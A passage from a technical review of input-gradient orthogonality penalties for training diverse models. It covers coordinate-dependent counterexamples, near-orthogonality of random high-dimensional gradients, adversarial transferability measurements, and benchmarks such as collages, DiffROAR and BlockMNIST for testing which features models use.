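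In a second test on the same dataset, the researchers trained the models on the half of the data nearest the origin and tested them on the rest. The squared cosine was again zero, but the errors were much less correlated, at 0.3. On raw image pixels, the 2022 experiments by Teney and colleagues did produce trivial solutions.

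## Must models that use different features have orthogonal gradients?

No. Two models can rely on entirely separate features and still have gradients far from a right angle, because that angle depends on how the input happens to be recorded. Suppose a camera photographs a painted object next to a white card. Let z₁ be the logarithm of the paint's reflectance (the share of light it sends back) and z₂ the logarithm of the lamp's brightness. The two vary independently from photograph to photograph, each with variance 1. A surface looks as bright as its reflectance times the light falling on it, and logarithms turn products into sums. On a logarithmic scale and leaving out constants, a pixel on the object and a pixel on the card therefore record

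x₁ = z₁ + z₂

x₂ = z₂.

One model outputs the paint's reflectance and the other the lamp's brightness:

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = z₁

g(x) = x₂ = z₂.

Repainting the object changes only f, and turning up the lamp changes only g, so the models use semantically different features. But their gradients are (1, −1) and (0, 1), which have a squared cosine of 0.5. The orthogonality penalty is half as large for this pair as for two identical models.

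If we keep f and change g until the penalty is zero, the gradient of g must be a multiple of (1, 1), so g becomes x₁ + x₂, or z₁ + 2z₂. This model responds to both the paint and the lamp, and its output has a correlation of 1/√5, or 0.45, with that of f, whereas the original g was uncorrelated with f. If we keep g instead, f becomes x₁, which also mixes the two features, and the correlation is 0.71.

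The unsquared dot product is −1 for the original pair, so that penalty would favour it, but only by luck. If x₁ were z₁ − z₂, the dot product would be +1.

The trouble arises because Ross and colleagues linked orthogonal gradients to independence using random noise that changes each pixel separately. In this scene, the card can brighten while the object stays the same only if the lamp brightens and the paint darkens by the same amount. Noise that brightens the card's pixel therefore raises g and lowers f, although the lamp and the paint vary independently in real photographs.

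### Ignoring a feature

For f to ignore the lamp, it must not change when z₂ changes and z₁ stays fixed. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂z₂ = ∇f · ∂x/∂z₂,

so ∇f has to be orthogonal to the direction in which the lamp moves the image. Turning up the lamp brightens both pixels equally, which is the direction (1, 1), and ∇f = (1, −1) is orthogonal to it. Repainting the object moves the image along (1, 0), and ∇g = (0, 1) is orthogonal to that. Neither condition requires the two gradients to be orthogonal to each other.

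*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives an example of the same geometry inside language models. The vectors that represent "cat" and "happy" in this example are not orthogonal, but two linear probes (simple functions that read a feature from a network's activations) still separate the features perfectly, because each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's vector.

The gradients are orthogonal when the features occupy separate pixels. Teney and colleagues tested their method on such images, collages of four pictures side by side. But paint and lighting affect the same pixels, as do an object's shape and its pose. The chain-rule condition also covers these cases, but using it requires knowing how each feature changes the image, which the gradient penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

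### A nonlinear counterexample

Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, showed that the problem also arises with nonlinear data. In their model, the label Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability and there are two hidden vectors, Z₁ with k entries and Z₂ with m entries, where k is larger than m. Given the label, the vectors are independent Gaussians with means Yμ₁ and Yμ₂ and variance 1 in every entry. The observed input has two parts:

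X = (φ(Z₁ − Z₂), Z₂).

Z₂ is padded with zeros to length k for the subtraction, and φ can be any smooth function with a smooth inverse. The best classifier that uses only Z₁ has log-odds 2μ₁·Z₁, and the best one that uses only Z₂ has log-odds 2μ₂·Z₂. Xu and colleagues proved that the expected dot product of these classifiers' gradients is zero only if the first m entries of μ₁ are orthogonal to μ₂. These means describe how strongly each hidden entry indicates the label, and there is no general reason for them to be orthogonal.

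They also showed that the penalty can prefer a worse partner for the first classifier. Their example has k = 3 and m = 2, and all entries of μ₁ and μ₂ equal 1. Written in terms of the five observed inputs, the log-odds are twice these scores:

| Classifier | Score | Squared cosine with the first | Correlation with the first, given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: all of Z₁ | 2x₁ + 5x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ | 1 | 1 |
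| Z₂ only | x₄ + x₅ | 0.06 | 0 |
| First two entries of Z₁ | −x₁ + x₄ + x₅ | 0 | 0.82 |

These scores require transposing the matrix printed in the paper. The last two classifiers are equally accurate, so a loss with the orthogonality penalty is lower for the one that reuses two thirds of the first classifier's evidence. Xu and colleagues' general condition for this outcome is slightly too loose, because a strongly negative term would make the squared cosine large again, but the numerical example does not depend on that condition.

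Their own method does not use gradients. They call two variables orthogonal if they are independent given the label and together determine the input through a smooth, invertible map. Rewriting the input in other coordinates doesn't affect this definition. Starting from a classifier p₁ that uses one variable and a full classifier that uses everything, they obtain the second classifier by division:

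p₂(y) ∝ p(y) · p_full(y | x) / p₁(y | x).

With equally common classes, this subtracts the first classifier's log-odds from the full classifier's. In the Gaussian model, it leaves exactly 2μ₂·Z₂.

Xu and colleagues used such classifiers to control image editing. In one test, the task was to change a digit's colour but keep the background's. A standard method kept the background colour in 14.3% of images, and adding an orthogonal classifier raised this to 100%. In a test on portraits, which involved changing facial signs of gender, the share of images that kept the original hair colour rose from 16.8% to 57.4%. For these results, the researchers trained p₁ on specially balanced data so that it would use only the intended feature.

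That requirement limits the method as a replacement for the gradient penalty, which doesn't need such a classifier. The division also needs predicted probabilities above zero, so it fails when each feature determines the label perfectly, as bird shapes and blue skies might in a training set. The full classifier may also miss a feature because of the simplicity bias. Xu and colleagues suggest gradient penalties as one way to reduce this problem.

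### Choosing coordinates means choosing weights

Suppose we write the input in new coordinates x′ = Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. The models still give the same output for the same photograph, but each gradient is multiplied by the inverse transpose of A. In terms of the old gradients, the new dot product is

∇fᵀM∇g, with M = (AᵀA)⁻¹.

Choosing linear coordinates therefore means choosing the weights M, and the pixel penalty sets M to the identity matrix. Computing gradients on learned features also means choosing coordinates, usually nonlinear ones. Projecting gradients onto the data manifold is another choice of M.

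*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) confirms that rewriting a network's weights without changing its function leaves the input gradients unchanged. Rewriting the input, however, can change them.

The matrix M determines which input changes count as equally small. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013) explains that the direction of steepest ascent depends on M, because it is the direction that raises a function most for a step of a given length. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) notes that a gradient's components are the partial derivatives when the inner product is Euclidean. Both works are about changing a system's parameters, but the same mathematics applies to inputs. It therefore applies to the definition of local independence in the 2019 paper by Ross and colleagues, which moves the input to the point within a distance ε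 where g is greatest.

If we measure distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction, steepest ascent follows Σ∇g, where Σ is the data's covariance matrix, and M becomes Σ. For the camera,

Σ = [2 1; 1 1],

with the semicolon separating the rows. Then Σ∇g = (1, 1), which is the direction in which the lamp really moves the pixels. Since f does not change in that direction, the weighted product is zero. For any two linear models, ∇fᵀΣ∇g is the covariance of their outputs over the data.

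This also explains why feature scaling matters. Ross and colleagues standardised every variable in their benchmark experiments, dividing each by its standard deviation. In the original units, this is the same as making M a diagonal matrix of variances. Standardising removes the effect of measurement units but ignores covariances, so it cannot undo the mixing of the lamp and the paint. The entries below are squared cosines under each choice of M.

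| M | z₁ and z₂ | z₁ and z₁ + 2z₂ | z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (raw pixels) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Variances only (standardised pixels) | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Full covariance | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Only the full covariance gives the separate features a score of zero. But it also gives zero for z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, which are uncorrelated even though each mixes paint and lamp. If the features are Gaussian, the two mixtures are also independent, so they satisfy the definition by Xu and colleagues, who acknowledge that several pairs of variables can do so for the same data. We therefore can't use statistical independence to determine which pair a person would name.

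In the training sets that motivate the penalty, both features predict the label, so they correlate with each other. Suppose the label y is −1 or 1, and z₁ and z₂ each equal 2y plus independent noise with variance 1. Either feature alone then classifies 97.7% of examples correctly, but their correlation over the whole dataset is 0.8. If M were the overall covariance, the penalty would be high simply because both models are accurate. The covariance within each class is still [2 1; 1 1], so using that as M makes the penalty zero again.

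Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles*, scale each model's input gradient to length one and push the gradients apart. They use the covariance of the training data to push hardest in the directions where the data vary most. They report better accuracy and calibration than ordinary ensembles on perturbed images, but training takes about three times as long. Their aim was robustness, and their distance measure is greatest when gradients point in opposite directions, so the result does not show that the models use separate features.

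*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies a similar correction to language models. Correlations in the data can distort ordinary angles between concept vectors, so the paper adjusts for their covariance, after which independent concepts tend to be roughly orthogonal. This orthogonality is weak evidence, however, because random concepts can also be nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. The linear representation hypothesis is roughly that networks represent concepts as directions, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Similarly, a claim that two gradients are orthogonal is incomplete unless it specifies the coordinates.

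### Does a large enough set of models separate the features?

Teney and colleagues conceded that semantic disentanglement could not be guaranteed, but they claimed a weaker guarantee, that the models in a large enough set cannot be split into simpler, locally independent functions. They based this on the maximal set defined in the 2018 paper by Ross and colleagues. A set of accurate classifiers is complete if no other accurate classifier is locally independent of all its members. A maximal set is a complete set of the largest possible size whose members are locally independent of one another. Ross and colleagues claimed that this encourages simple functions, but they left the theory to future work and saw "room to improve this definition".

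The accuracy requirement is essential, because any linear function f of two or more inputs can otherwise be split. Take a linear function h whose gradient is orthogonal to ∇f and equally long. Then

f = (f + h)/2 + (f − h)/2,

and the gradients of the two halves are orthogonal, because (∇f + ∇h)·(∇f − ∇h) = ‖∇f‖² − ‖∇h‖² = 0. A guarantee of simplicity must therefore rule out such splits by requiring the parts to be accurate classifiers.

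Even with that requirement, the result depends on the coordinates. In the labelled version of the camera example, suppose a classifier counts as accurate if it is right at least 97% of the time. The functions z₁ and z₁ + 2z₂ have orthogonal pixel gradients, and their accuracies are 97.7% and 99.6%. The same is true of z₁ + z₂ and z₂, whose accuracies are 99.8% and 97.7%. With only two inputs, no third nonzero gradient can be orthogonal to both gradients in a pair. Both pairs are therefore maximal sets for the same data, and each contains a mixture of z₁ and z₂.

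The mixture z₁ + z₂ is the sum of two accurate classifiers, z₁ and z₂. In pixel coordinates, their gradients are not orthogonal, so the definition does not allow this split. If we write the input as (z₁, z₂), the gradients are orthogonal and the same mixture is decomposable. Whether a function is "simpler" in this sense therefore depends on the coordinates. A linear change of coordinates does not alter the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary, but that number cannot distinguish these functions, since each has a boundary with one piece.

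The choice of set affects performance on OOD data. If the lamp is no longer related to the label, a model that uses z₁ is still 97.7% accurate, but one that uses z₁ + z₂ falls to about 75% and one that uses z₂ falls to 50%. The second maximal set contains no robust model, although it has no penalty and its training accuracy is at least as high as that of the truly separate pair.

The guarantee is also hard to apply to the models that Teney and colleagues trained. Their dot-product penalty does not force gradients to be orthogonal, and confirming that a set is complete would require ruling out every other accurate classifier. They warn that too few models may leave robust and spurious features entangled, while too many may split one robust solution into parts.

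The supporting experiments in the 2018 paper offer little evidence about features with oblique gradients. Ross and colleagues generated two-dimensional data from three pairs of functions, such as 2xy and x² − y². The two functions in each pair have orthogonal gradients everywhere. Penalised networks recovered each pair fairly well, whereas ordinary training produced mixtures. The four functions in a larger test with eight inputs also have orthogonal gradients, because each uses its own two inputs. A third experiment used learned features of simple images, in which a shape's scale was entangled with its position. The penalised models separated horizontal and vertical position almost perfectly but had more difficulty with scale.

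Ross and colleagues expected their method to recover the right functions even from a representation that distorts them, as long as the distortion is conformal, meaning it preserves angles. The way the camera mixes paint and lamp does not preserve angles, and there is no general reason to expect the process that turns objects and lighting into pixels to preserve them.

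## Are gradients in high dimensions nearly orthogonal without any penalty?

For photographs they often are, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to a right angle. To see how close, let u and v be independent random vectors of length one in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely. Rotating the space changes no angles, so we can turn it until v points along the first axis. The cosine is then u₁, the first entry of u. Positive and negative values of u₁ are equally likely, so its mean is zero. The squares of the d entries sum to 1 and all have the same mean, so

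E[cos²(u, v)] = E[u₁²] = 1/d.

The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the same scale. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the limiting distribution of angles between random vectors, including the smallest and largest angles in a large collection.

| Input | d | Standard deviation of the cosine | Expected squared cosine | One standard deviation as an angle from 90° |
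|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with 50 columns | 50 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 8.1° |
| Greyscale digit, 28×28 | 784 | 0.036 | 0.0013 | 2.0° |
| Colour photograph, 32×32 | 3,072 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 1.0° |
| Colour photograph, 224×224 | 150,528 | 0.0026 | 0.000007 | 0.15° |

If two models trained on small colour photographs have an orthogonality penalty of 0.0003, their gradients are thus no closer to a right angle than two unrelated directions would be. The chance level may be higher, because gradients need not spread evenly over the input space. If the random parts of both gradients lie in the same tenth of the dimensions, the expected squared cosine is ten times as large.

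### A shared feature hidden by random directions

Suppose two models of 32×32 colour photographs respond to the same feature, and s is the direction of length one in which that feature changes the image. The rest of each gradient is random. With both gradients scaled to length one, let

∇f = 0.1 s + 0.995 n_f

∇g = 0.1 s + 0.995 n_g,

where n_f and n_g are independent random directions at right angles to s. The shared part carries 0.1², or 1%, of each squared length. The cosine is

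cos(∇f, ∇g) = 0.01 + 0.99 n_f·n_g.

The cosine similarity between the models' gradients has a mean of 0.01, but its random term has a standard deviation of about 0.018, so we could not tell these models from unrelated ones from a single photograph. The expected penalty is 0.0004, compared with 0.0003 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones.

The models may still give almost the same outputs on natural data. If photographs vary with a standard deviation of 1 along s and 0.01 along every other direction, the outputs of two linear models with these gradients correlate at 0.99. Chance alone brings the gradients within about a degree of a right angle, so the off-manifold parts don't have to be chosen to cancel the shared part, as they were in the earlier examples.

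Averaging the signed cosine over many photographs can reveal the 0.01 overlap because the random terms cancel. If those terms are independent across photographs, about 29 photographs put the mean three standard errors above zero. The penalty averages the squared cosine, which would need roughly ten times as many photographs because squaring makes the random terms positive, so they no longer cancel.

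### Directions left over from the starting weights

That independence is doubtful if the random directions come from a network's starting weights. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show how this can happen in a network with m hidden units:

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x).

The entries of each weight vector wᵢ are initialized from a Gaussian with variance 1/d. Each output weight uᵢ is fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m, and training changes only the wᵢ. The data lie exactly on a linear subspace, and the remaining ℓ dimensions are orthogonal to it. As in the linear model discussed earlier, gradient descent only adds multiples of training inputs to wᵢ, so the component of wᵢ orthogonal to the subspace keeps its initial value throughout training.

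At an input x, the network's gradient is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active units, those for which wᵢ·x is positive. Melamed and colleagues prove that when k units are active, the off-subspace part of this gradient has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)), with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). They report that 216 principal components, the directions of greatest variation, account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. If we treat the other 2,856 dimensions as off-subspace and half the units are active, the lower bound is 0.48.

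The part along the data may be much shorter. Inputs are typically about √d apart, so Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, estimate the average slope between two inputs at around 1/√d, or 0.018 here. The estimate omits constants, but it suggests that a 1% share for the meaningful part is not an extreme assumption.

Melamed and Caruana then compare two such networks that start from different random weights. Whether a unit is active at an input on the subspace depends only on the on-subspace part of its weights, which is independent of the off-subspace part. The off-subspace parts of the two networks' gradients are therefore independent Gaussian vectors. The earlier baseline applies with ℓ in place of d, so their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√ℓ, or 0.019 for the CIFAR-10 figures.

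The published theorem also states that cosines above a fixed multiple of 1/√ℓ are exponentially rare. The proof does not establish this, because it uses a factor of 1/m², but output weights of size 1/√m give a factor of 1/m. About one pair of gradients in twenty has a cosine above 2/√ℓ, however large the input or the network. The error does not affect the 1/√ℓ scale of the cosines.

The same leftover weights contribute to the gradient at every input, and only the set of active units changes. Melamed and colleagues accordingly find that, when ℓ is large enough relative to m, a single small off-subspace change can flip the predictions for many inputs. Because the weights are shared, averaging over photographs removes only part of the chance error. If any two photographs have half their active units in common, the average cosine for one pair of networks keeps a chance error of about 0.009 however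 many photographs we use, nearly as large as the 0.01 we are looking for. Ten networks form 45 pairs with uncorrelated chance errors, so averaging over the pairs as well reduces the error to about 0.0013.

Melamed and colleagues also show that smaller starting weights or strong enough weight decay shorten the leftover part. In the two-layer model, weight decay shrinks the off-subspace weights without changing their direction. If it cut the random parts in our example to a tenth of their length, the mean cosine would rise from 0.01 to 0.50, although the models would use the same feature as much as before.

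It is less clear how far the theory applies to modern image networks. Photographs do not lie exactly on a linear subspace. A convolutional filter receives small patches, such as 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. Natural patches vary at least slightly in all 27 dimensions, so training can change every part of the filter. The widely used optimiser Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which can also move the weights off the data subspace.

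Melamed and Caruana use the theory in a way that conflicts with the orthogonality penalty. To explain a text classifier's decision, they retrain it several times and look for words whose gradients are short but similar across the networks. They take dissimilar gradients as a sign of off-manifold noise. For a negative film review, this method picked words from phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot", whereas the words with the longest gradients were mostly neutral. Their evidence is a few illustrations, but if they are right, the meaningful parts of the gradients are those that are similar across networks.

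### Angles between trained networks

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured the angles between the input gradients of five ImageNet classifiers (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. The mean cosine was 0.03 to 0.04 between ResNets and 0.01 to 0.02 for the other pairs, and they described the gradients as orthogonal. But for 224×224 photographs, even 0.01 is about four times the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions, and averaging over 100 images should make chance deviations smaller still. The gradients are therefore nearly orthogonal but probably overlap more than unrelated directions would.

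Alterations prepared on one of these networks usually made the others misclassify images. When Liu and colleagues moved each photograph along one network's gradient by an average of about 23 brightness levels out of 255 (root mean square), another network classified only 7 to 25% of the images correctly. Random noise of the same size left 67 to 86% correct, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. These changes were large, and when a different method altered images by only 1 to 2 levels, the other networks still classified 84 to 100% correctly.

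Transfer is also imperfect evidence that two networks use the same feature. When images altered with VGG-16's gradient fooled both networks in a pair, the two gave the same wrong label in only 13 to 35% of cases.

Some image networks have much more closely aligned gradients. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) compared the gradients of five independently trained CIFAR-10 networks using coherence, which Kariyappa and Qureshi define as the largest cosine between any two gradients in a set. The average coherence was well above 0.2, whereas the largest cosine among ten pairs of random directions would be about 0.03. The leftover-weights theory cannot explain this much alignment on its own, so some of it must come from training.

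The gap between measured and random gradients is even larger on tabular data. Ross and colleagues retrained small networks from different random weights on five benchmark datasets and on hospital records, and the average squared cosine between their gradients was between 0.8 and 1. Random directions in a table with 50 columns would average 0.02. Without the penalty, the squared cosine in these experiments also roughly tracked the correlation between the models' errors. If the penalty lowers the squared cosine from 1 to 0 on such data, it has changed the models substantially, though not necessarily in the features they use.

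The input changes that fool two networks can align before either network has learned anything useful. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) trained two fully connected networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and measured the angle between the input changes that would fool each one, averaged over 100 test photographs and counting opposite directions as aligned. The angle was nearly 90° before training. After one step of Adam, with a different batch of 128 photographs for each network, it was below 40°, although both networks were still at chance accuracy (50%).

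BenShmuel attributes this to the first layer. In a separate test with ordinary gradient descent, one step on different batches of photographs changed the two networks' first-layer weights in directions about 74 to 76° apart on average, whereas random vectors are roughly 89° apart. Adam strengthens the effect because its first step changes nearly all weights by the same amount, however small their gradients are. A high cosine may therefore reflect the optimiser and the general look of the photographs rather than a feature that both networks have learned.

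Recent work adds further reasons for caution:

- *FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 models based on the wiring of the fly's visual system with ordinary convolutional networks. The fly models had a mean cosine of 0.14, and convolutional networks of the same size had −0.08. At a fixed size, perturbations transferred in 61% and 50% of cases respectively. The second figure rests on very few pairs of networks.
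- *The Scissors Effect* (2026) compared a network's gradient at a photograph with its own gradient after slight noise. The mean cosine was 0.85 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.64 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A cosine of 0.64 is an angle of 50°, and there was only one network.
- *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained small networks that had to store more features than they had dimensions. Attacks transferred in 98% of cases when correlations in the data led the networks to arrange the features alike, but in only 5% when the features were uncorrelated and the arrangements differed.

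*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) found that retrained networks gave inconsistent gradient-based explanations and took this to suggest that the networks reach their predictions by different processes, even where the predictions agree. They do in the literal sense that they respond differently to pixel changes, but so do the two models with the 1% shared part. The angle between gradients alone does not distinguish the two cases. Untrained networks, which have learned no features, also have nearly orthogonal gradients.

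### How much training signal remains

The orthogonality penalty also weakens as the gradients approach a right angle. Let θ be the angle between ∇f and ∇g. If we hold ∇g fixed and turn ∇f, the penalty cos²θ changes at a rate of |sin 2θ| per radian. This rate is 1 at 45° and 0.6 at a squared cosine of 0.9, which is typical of the tabular models. For 32×32 photographs, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.018, and at that cosine the rate is only 0.036. For 224×224 photographs, the rate at one standard deviation is 0.005.

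A larger λ partly compensates for this, but Ross and colleagues tried values only up to 10, and even at 10 the expected penalty in our example adds just 0.004 to the loss for each term in the sum. A larger λ also would not target the shared feature. Suppose the cosine at some photograph is exactly 0.01. The most direct way to remove it is to subtract 0.01∇g from ∇f, which turns ∇f by about half a degree and shrinks its shared part from 0.1 to 0.099. The penalty is then zero, but 99% of the shared part remains. The random parts now have a slightly negative dot product, which cancels the shared part's contribution to the cosine.

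The penalty has more alignment to remove when the networks' gradients start out better aligned. If the shared part carried 20% of each squared length, the same step would turn ∇f by about 12° and still leave roughly four fifths of the shared part. Training adjusts weights rather than gradients directly, so it may change the gradients differently, and the classification loss also affects which parts can change.

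Penalizing the unsquared dot product still pushes ∇f away from ∇g when the two are orthogonal, because the dot product's derivative with respect to ∇f is ∇g at every angle. In the example with the 1% shared part, however, 99% of the squared length of that push lies along g's random direction, so the penalty mainly makes the random parts more opposed.

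## What evidence would show that two models use different features?

The most direct evidence comes from changing one feature at a time and checking whether each model's decisions change. A randomisation test does this across a whole dataset by keeping one feature tied to the label and giving the others random values. A model can then score above chance only by using the feature that still predicts the label.

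### The collages benchmark

Teney and colleagues built such a test for their 2021 paper. Each image is a square of four greyscale tiles, one from each of four public image collections, and each tile shows one of two classes.

| Tile | Label 0 | Label 1 | Accuracy when only this tile is predictive in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0 | 1 | 99.7% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0 | 1 | 89.7% |
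| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | pullover | coat | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | automobile | truck | 68.7% |

In the 51,200 training collages, all four tiles match the label. A collage labelled 1 contains a handwritten 1, a house number 1, a coat and a truck, so a network could learn the task from any tile or combination of tiles. In each of the four test sets of 10,240 collages, one tile still matches the label, while the other three show either of their classes at random. The test tiles come from the test portions of the original collections, so memorising training images does not help.

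The last column of the table gives a ceiling for each test set, which Teney and colleagues obtained by training the same small network on collages in which only one tile was predictive. A score of 65% is therefore close to the best possible on the CIFAR-10 set but poor on the MNIST set.

Two models use different tiles if they score above chance on different test sets. A model that uses only the handwritten digit scores nearly 100% on the MNIST set and about 50% on the others, as ordinary networks do. A model that recognised all four tiles perfectly, weighted them equally and broke ties at random would score about 69% on every set. The CIFAR-10 ceiling is also about 69%, so we need all four scores to tell this model from one that uses only the CIFAR-10 tile.

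A model can score 50% on a tile's test set and still use that tile. Let m and s be 1 or −1 depending on the classes in the MNIST and SVHN tiles, and suppose a model's log-odds are 3m + s. The MNIST tile always determines the sign, so accuracy on the SVHN set is 50% even though the SVHN tile changes the model's confidence. Comparing log-odds instead of decisions would reveal the SVHN tile's effect.

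Tiles are also coarser than semantic features. Teney and colleagues (2022) noted that an ordinary network reaches about 99% accuracy on MNIST using only a few of the digit's pixels. A high score therefore shows that a model uses something in the tile, but not that it recognises the digit's shape.

Like any test that intervenes on features, this one requires a list of features and a way to change each one separately. In a test on bird photographs, a model that relied on an unlisted property, such as the perch, would score at chance on every test set. This is a limitation because the method is meant to discover features that nobody has listed.

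Photographic benchmarks usually offer a looser test. In Biased Activity Recognition (BAR), a set of photographs of six activities, the training images of climbing show people on rock, and the test images show people on ice. This breaks the link between the activity and its usual background, but clothing and equipment may change too, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which change caused it.

### Measures that need no list of features

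Other measures do not require naming the features, but they provide weaker evidence. The table lists them roughly from strongest to weakest, with the randomisation test at the top for comparison. Grad-CAM, in the last row, uses gradients to weight a network's internal feature maps to show which regions of an image support a prediction.

| Test | What a difference between two models establishes | What remains open |
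|---|---|---|
| Randomising one feature at a time | A named feature affects one model's decisions but not the other's | Features missing from the list |
| Disagreement on OOD data | The models are different functions on those inputs | Which feature causes the disagreement |
| Correlation of errors | The models are not near-copies | Whether the errors differ because of features or noise |
| Spread of OOD accuracy | Some models suit the new data better | Whether those models use other features or use the same ones better |
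| Transfer of adversarial examples | The models respond differently to small, crafted changes | Whether they differ on natural images |
| Similarity of representations | The networks encode inputs differently | Which encoded features affect the output |
| Overlap of gradient or Grad-CAM maps | The outputs are sensitive to different regions | Whether the models rely on those regions |

Error correlation can mislead in both directions. Suppose a blue sky predicts the label "bird" perfectly, and two models estimate its colour from separate halves of the sky's pixels, with independent noise. Each model makes a mistake only when its own noise hides the colour, so their errors are uncorrelated even though both use the sky. Now suppose one model uses the bird's shape and the other uses the sky, neither ever misreads its feature, and 5% of the test labels are wrong. Both models are marked wrong on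 exactly those photographs, so their errors correlate perfectly although their features differ.

Disagreement on OOD data avoids the problem of wrong labels, but more disagreement is not always better. In 2022, Teney and colleagues defined how underspecified a task is by the set of accurate models with distinct OOD predictions, and required every pair to disagree with a probability close to 1. With two classes, at most two models can meet that condition, because any third model must agree with one of them on each input. Two models that always disagree may also use the same feature and draw opposite conclusions from it. By contrast, if one model uses the MNIST tile and the other uses the SVHN tile, they should disagree on about half of the collages when both tiles vary at random.

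OOD accuracy can vary widely between models trained without any penalty. Camelyon17 is a set of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, which a model must label as tumour or normal. Its creators trained the same kind of network from ten random starting points and found large differences in accuracy at new hospitals. A narrow spread is no more informative, since two models can rely on different spurious features and fail equally badly.

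Some measures of representational similarity avoid the problem of mismatched channels by comparing which pairs of inputs each network represents as alike. But models can share identical representations and still use different features. Teney and colleagues trained many classifiers on the same frozen extractor for Camelyon17, so they all received the same activations. Some still used information that the extractor's original classifier had ignored.

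### Do large gradients mark what a model uses?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with larger gradients matter more to a network's prediction. They trained a network and ranked the pixels of each image by the size of their gradients. They then made two new datasets, one keeping only the top k% of each image's pixels and the other only the bottom k%, with the remaining pixels set to zero. They trained a fresh network on each dataset and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. This difference, which should be zero for a random ranking, is called DiffROAR, after an earlier test, ROAR ("remove and retrain").

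For small fully connected networks, DiffROAR was positive on SVHN but no better than for a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 (80,000 photographs in ten broad classes), it was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the new networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest.

Networks trained on adversarial examples did much better. At k = 20%, three other architectures had differences of about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, but about 15 points after adversarial training.

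Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which features were informative. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information. Trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the uninformative block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the networks' gradients highlighted both blocks. When the researchers always put the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

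In feature leakage, the gradient at one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. This has been proved possible in an idealised, infinitely wide network. If the signal can appear in any of several positions, there is an optimal classifier (one with the largest possible margin) whose gradient is equally large at all of them.

Feature leakage gives an orthogonality penalty something to change besides the feature in use. Let x₁ and x₂ be the signals in the top and bottom blocks. In each image, one is 1 or −1, according to the label, and the other is 0. Consider

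f(x) = x₁ + x₂

g(x) = (x₁ + x₂)(1 − 2x₁x₂).

Since x₁x₂ is always zero in the data, f and g give the same output on every image. When the digit is at the top, their gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. The models respond the same way to the digit and differ only in how they would respond to a second digit in the empty block.

### Objections to the gradient tests

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR assumes the retrained network learns the same features as the original. That assumption is least plausible when several features predict the label, which is when someone would want a diversity penalty. For example, a model might use only the CIFAR-10 tile of a collage and have a perfectly accurate gradient map. A new network trained on that tile alone would reach about 69% accuracy. If the quarter of the pixels with the smallest gradients happened to be the MNIST tile,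 a network trained on those pixels would reach nearly 100%. DiffROAR, the first accuracy minus the second, would be about −31 points even though the map correctly identified the tile the model used.

The shape of the removed area also affects such tests. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph in the CUB-200 dataset and retrained a classifier on the rest. Its accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels but only 28% when they removed one random rectangle. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the map's ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the outline of the removed pixels can reveal the class to the retrained network.

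Song and colleagues tested ROAR and a variant called ROAD, not DiffROAR, but the bias could affect DiffROAR too. Retraining still has an advantage because, without it, a drop in accuracy may only mean that the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. For this reason, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, calls ROAR one of the more defensible tests.

None of these objections applies to BlockMNIST, where the informative block is known and the blanking experiment confirms that the networks use it. A better reply is that the gradients there correctly measure something else, namely which small changes would affect the output. Drawing part of a digit in the empty block might well affect it. Shah and colleagues accept that this is intuitive in hindsight but warn that a reader could mistake the highlighted block for evidence behind the current prediction.

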